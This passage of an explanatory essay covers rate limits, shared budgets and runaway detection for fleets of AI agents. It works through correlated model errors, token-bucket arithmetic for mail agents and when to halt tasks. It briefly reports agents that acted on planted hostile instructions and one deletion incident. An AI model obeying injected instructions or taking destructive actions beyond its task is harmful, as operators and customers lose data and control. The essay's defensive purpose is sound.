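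Podala Narasimha considers a sudden rise in refused calls a strong sign that somebody has planted hostile instructions in something the agent read, and suggests a circuit breaker that opens after repeated refusals.

### Copies of one model may fail alike

Suppose each of 40 agents has a 1% chance of going wrong on a given day. If they fail independently, three or more will go wrong on less than 1% of days, so a limit on each agent contains nearly all the damage. If they always fail together, the average number of failures is the same, but all 40 go wrong at once on one day in 100, and on those days only a limit on the whole group helps much.

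Real agents are probably somewhere in between. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small language model answer questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors, *ρ*, was about 0.70, where 0 would mean that they erred independently and 1 that they always erred together. The researchers converted this into an effective number of independent agents:

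*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* at 0.70, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. The formula's result can't exceed 1/*ρ*, also about 1.4, however many copies there are. In the experiment, 40 copies were equivalent to about 1.5.

Correlated errors matter when one agent checks another's work. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, 9% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.70, about 24% get past both, so the second reviewer adds little.

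Mixing models only partly helps. Models from four different companies had an average correlation of 0.40, and at that level two reviewers would both miss about 17%. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. These models had at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models, and testing them on questions about misconceptions may exaggerate how alike they are. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so using larger models may not help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that counting providers can overstate how diverse a system is.

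Agents can also act alike because they have read the same text. Mohammadi examined records from a public test in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered an instruction took the same kind of outside action. Putting each agent in its own cell would not have prevented this if the agents in every cell had read the instruction.

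The remedy is to set a shared limit across all the cells and to release each new model, prompt or tool to one cell first. Starting with one cell contains a fault that appears quickly, but a short trial can miss a rare fault like AT&T's.

### Ten thousand agents can be legitimate

In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found a proof about 88 hours after the first ones started, showing that the equations can break down. The work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

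Judged by volume alone, the mathematics project was far more alarming than the July incident, in which about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files. At its average rate, the project reached 70,000 messages in under two and a half hours. A limit on messages or agents low enough to stop the agents in July would also have stopped the proof.

The important difference is what the agents could affect. The mathematics agents could run code and read a stored copy of the Internet, and OpenAI says it isolated and monitored them. A wrong idea wasted computing time but didn't delete anyone's data. A computer then spent another 17 hours checking the final proof.

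OpenAI divided the agents it used for this and other problems into groups and let them communicate only within their own group. It then used Codex, its coding agent, to pass the most useful findings between groups. An error in one group would stay there unless Codex passed it on. OpenAI's stated reason for using several groups was to explore different approaches, not to contain errors.

An operator can let many agents think and read in parallel while tightly limiting outside actions, much as Wang proposed for agents that create other agents. Before a large job starts, the operator can register how many agents it will use, how long it should take and how much it may spend. If a job registers 10,000 agents and no outgoing emails, running all 10,000 agents should not trigger an alarm, but sending a single email should.

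### A halted task can leave work half done

Unlike a dropped packet, an agent stopped partway through a task may leave something to clean up. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customers to a new price plan. Each customer needs a database change, a new invoice and an email, so the job takes 3,000 calls. If the budget is 2,000 calls, the agent will be stopped with 1,000 still to make.

For the same budget, the order of the work determines how much damage the stop does. If the agent deals with one customer at a time, it finishes 666 customers before the budget runs out, and the 667th gets a new price and an invoice but no email. If the agent changes the whole database first and then creates all the invoices, the budget runs out before it sends any emails, and all 1,000 customers get a higher bill without an explanation.

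The gateway can avoid both problems by reserving three calls before the agent starts on each customer. The agent would then stop after finishing 666 customers, with two calls unused. Mohammadi's ledger similarly reserves the charge before an action, confirms it when the action takes effect and returns it if the agent cancels.

An agent should not finish its current unit of work when that work is causing the harm. If it is sending money to the wrong accounts, it should stop before the next payment, even if this leaves its records inconsistent. Operators need both a gentle stop, which lets agents finish what they have started, and an immediate one. They also need a small separate budget for cleanup, because an exhausted main budget would otherwise block repairs.

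Repairs can also be dangerous. While looking for the cause of the runaway orders, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old function then started running on those servers too, with the system still connected to the market. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting the system first would have given the engineers time to test their theory safely.

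### The case for counting actions

Even with these differences, operators have good reasons to keep simple counts instead of replacing them with prices and risk scores. A cap of 200 calls doesn't require anyone to judge how harmful each call is, so it also works against faults that nobody predicted. A developer can add it in an afternoon and test it by making the 201st call. Prices need constant upkeep, and Mohammadi's results show that they can fail without anyone noticing.

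Count limits also suit runaway loops, which Podala Narasimha regards as the most likely harm in practice because they don't need an attacker. A flat ceiling on the amount of text did well in the tests of attacks that inflate an agent's bill.

But a limit on the number of actions can't prevent a single harmful one, such as the PocketOS deletion. A value limit would have stopped that call only if somebody had assigned a value to the volume beforehand. An action that would be unacceptable even once needs a permission rule or a person's approval.

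Count limits suit actions that are tolerable once but harmful in large numbers, such as emails, small refunds and restarts. They are also a useful backstop for all other actions, because prices and permissions may contain mistakes. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that even perfect limits would leave some risk, because a permitted action may still be unwise.

### Signs of runaway activity

Fixed limits stop a fault only after it has used up its allowance. Operators can sometimes act sooner by watching for signs that activity is out of control.

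One sign is an estimated R above 1. If each action records which earlier action triggered it, the operator can estimate R by dividing the number of new actions by the number of earlier ones. Fast growth is easy to detect. If ten actions trigger 20 more, the estimate is 2, with a 95% range of roughly 1.1 to 2.9 if they trigger actions independently. Slow growth takes much longer to confirm. If 100 actions trigger 120 more, the range is about 1.0 to 1.4, which doesn't quite rule out a stable process. The estimate is also usually too low during growth, because the newest actions haven't had time to trigger others.

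A coordinator that starts 1,000 agents for a legitimate job causes a false alarm, since one action has triggered 1,000. The operator can avoid this by waiting to see whether those agents start more of their own, but a real runaway would keep growing in the meantime. The method misses a single large deletion and a loop in which each action triggers exactly one more. It also misses anything that spreads without a recorded link, like the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another.

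Repetition without progress is a better sign of a loop. Podala Narasimha suggests stopping an agent after several failed repairs of the same object, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. For example, an agent might keep restarting a program when the fault is in a database elsewhere. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) adds repeated contradictory observations and missing evidence to the reasons for stopping. The rule will cause false alarms for an agent trying its fiftieth approach to a hard proof, and for one that checks every minute whether a long job has finished, unless such checks are exempt. It can also miss an agent that varies its attempts slightly. A rule that looked for failures would have missed Knight's fault, because millions of the unwanted orders succeeded.

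Monitoring the rate of spending, in dollars per minute, requires no understanding of the task. It would have caught the ledger loop, which cost about $833 a minute, but it would also have flagged the Navier–Stokes project. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its mathematics problems would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, or about $1,230 a minute. OpenAI's actual costs may differ, but its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Comparing a job's spending with its registered budget would avoid this false alarm. Monitoring spending misses harmful actions that cost the operator little to run, such as a deletion, and it detects overspending too late if the billing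 data is a day old.

Load on shared services can reveal a group of agents even when each one looks normal. It exposed OpenAI's compromised package service in July. But month-end accounting or a popular product launch can produce the same load, and a service with plenty of spare capacity may show no strain. Load can also make monitoring unreliable. On the morning of Knight's failure, its monitoring program gave inaccurate reports because the volume of trades had delayed it. A monitor should therefore run on separate capacity and raise an alarm when its own data is late.

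Using several signs catches more faults but produces more false alarms. If each of the four wrongly flags 1% of healthy jobs, acting on any one of them could interrupt up to 4% of those jobs. A single sign might therefore only stop the agent from starting new tasks, while two together might pause it entirely.

An alarm must also reach someone who will act on it. In the 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. None of the four signs would have given a useful warning at PocketOS, because the first sign of trouble there was probably the deletion itself.

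### Forty mail agents

Suppose a company has 40 agents that send email. Each has its own token bucket with a burst allowance, *B*, of 20 messages and a refill rate, *r*, of two messages a minute. The company needs 30 minutes to detect a fault and stop the agents. If a bad update makes all of them send as fast as they can, each sends 20 + 2 × 30 = 80 messages in that time, and together they send 3,200. If each message has 50 recipients, that makes 160,000 deliveries.

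The company could instead use one shared bucket that counts recipients, with *B* at 200 and *r* at 20 a minute. The same fault could then reach at most 200 + 20 × 30 = 800 recipients. If correcting each wrong email costs $5 in staff time, the worst case falls from $800,000 to $4,000.

| Buckets | What they count | Most deliveries in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 separate, *B* = 20 and *r* = 2 | Messages | 160,000 |
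| One shared, *B* = 200 and *r* = 20 | Messages | 40,000 |
| 40 separate, *B* = 20 and *r* = 2 | Recipients | 3,200 |
| One shared, *B* = 200 and *r* = 20 | Recipients | 800 |

Counting recipients accounts for most of the improvement. The shared bucket cuts the total by another factor of four because it is smaller than the 40 separate buckets combined. The company could also get down to 800 with separate buckets by allowing each agent a burst of five recipients and one more every two minutes. But then no message could have more than five recipients, and a busy agent couldn't use the capacity that idle agents left unused.

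The shared bucket delays some legitimate mail. Suppose the agents normally send 12 replies a minute, each to one customer. The bucket refills faster than that, so replies almost never wait. But during one busy hour, the agents write 30 replies a minute. The 200 spare tokens cover the difference for 20 minutes, and then a queue forms. By the end of the hour, 400 replies are waiting, and a new one takes 20 minutes to go out. The queue clears 50 minutes later. About 1,800 replies go out late, by an average of ten minutes.

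A newsletter to 1,000 customers causes a longer delay. If the agents send a separate copy to each customer, the first 200 go out at once and the other 800 join the queue. If the gateway sends messages in the order they arrive, a customer who writes just after that waits 40 minutes for a reply, and the queue takes 100 minutes to clear. If the gateway sends replies first, customers hardly wait for them, but the last newsletter goes out after 100 minutes instead of 40. Few readers would mind a late newsletter, so sending replies first is better. A single message to all 1,000 customers could never go out, because the bucket holds only 200 tokens.

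For large planned mailings, a person could approve the text and the recipient list, then grant a one-time allowance for exactly the number of recipients on the list. Mohammadi recommends recording such exceptions separately, so that they don't increase the ordinary budget. Microsoft had to cancel its stricter mailbox limit partly because customers had no good alternative for bulk mail.

To avoid delays in the busy hour, the company can raise either *B* to 600 or *r* to 30. A 30-minute fault could then reach 1,200 people with the larger burst or 1,100 with the faster refill. But if nobody noticed the fault for 12 hours, the larger burst would allow 15,000 deliveries and the faster refill 21,800. The larger burst is therefore safer if faults may go unnoticed overnight.

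Faster detection is better than either. If *L* is the most recipients that the company is willing to reach by mistake and *T* is the time it needs to stop a fault, the highest safe refill rate is

*r* = (*L* − *B*)/*T*

With *L* at 800 and *B* at 200, the rate is 20 a minute if stopping takes 30 minutes, and 60 a minute if it takes 10. Stopping in 10 minutes would remove the delays in the busy hour without increasing the worst case.

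*T* has to include the time it takes to notice the fault, decide to act and make the stop take effect, including for messages already waiting in a queue. The company can measure it by planting a harmless fault and timing the response. Underestimating *T* is dangerous. In OpenAI's July incident, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert of 19 July and the start of the shutdown. With a delay that long, the shared bucket would allow nearly 6,900 deliveries instead of 800.

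To keep one faulty agent from using everyone's allowance, the company can set a smaller limit for each agent within the shared one, as Microsoft's toolkit does. If each agent may reach 20 recipients at once and two more a minute, a faulty agent can reach at most 80 people in 30 minutes, and the other 39 agents can keep working. In one of Mohammadi's tests, limiting a faulty workflow to 60% of the shared budget let an unaffected workflow get 89% of its actions through, up from 48%.

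The mail provider's limits apply too. With 40 paid licences on Exchange Online, Microsoft's organisation-wide quota is about 16,100 external recipients in 24 hours. With the company's shared bucket, a fault could use up this quota in about 13 hours, and the quota would then block external mail from the human staff too. A daily budget of, say, 10,000 recipients for the agents would stop them before they reached the quota and still leave room for ten hours of normal replies, or 7,200 recipients.

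### Choosing and changing the numbers

No formula can determine *L*, because it depends on how much harm the company is willing to risk. Brokers have the same problem when they choose thresholds under the SEC's market access rule. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the SEC's staff gave no method for choosing them and said only that it takes "reasonable business judgment".

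Regulators can still check whether a firm has used any judgement. *Market Access*, from FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, lists common failings. Some firms couldn't justify their thresholds, and others had no procedures for approving changes during the day or making sure temporary increases ended.

Agent operators could avoid these failings by recording a reason and an owner for each limit and giving every temporary increase an expiry time that the gateway enforces. If the company with 40 mail agents raised *r* from 20 to 100 for a product launch and forgot to lower it, the same 30-minute fault could reach 3,200 people instead of 800.
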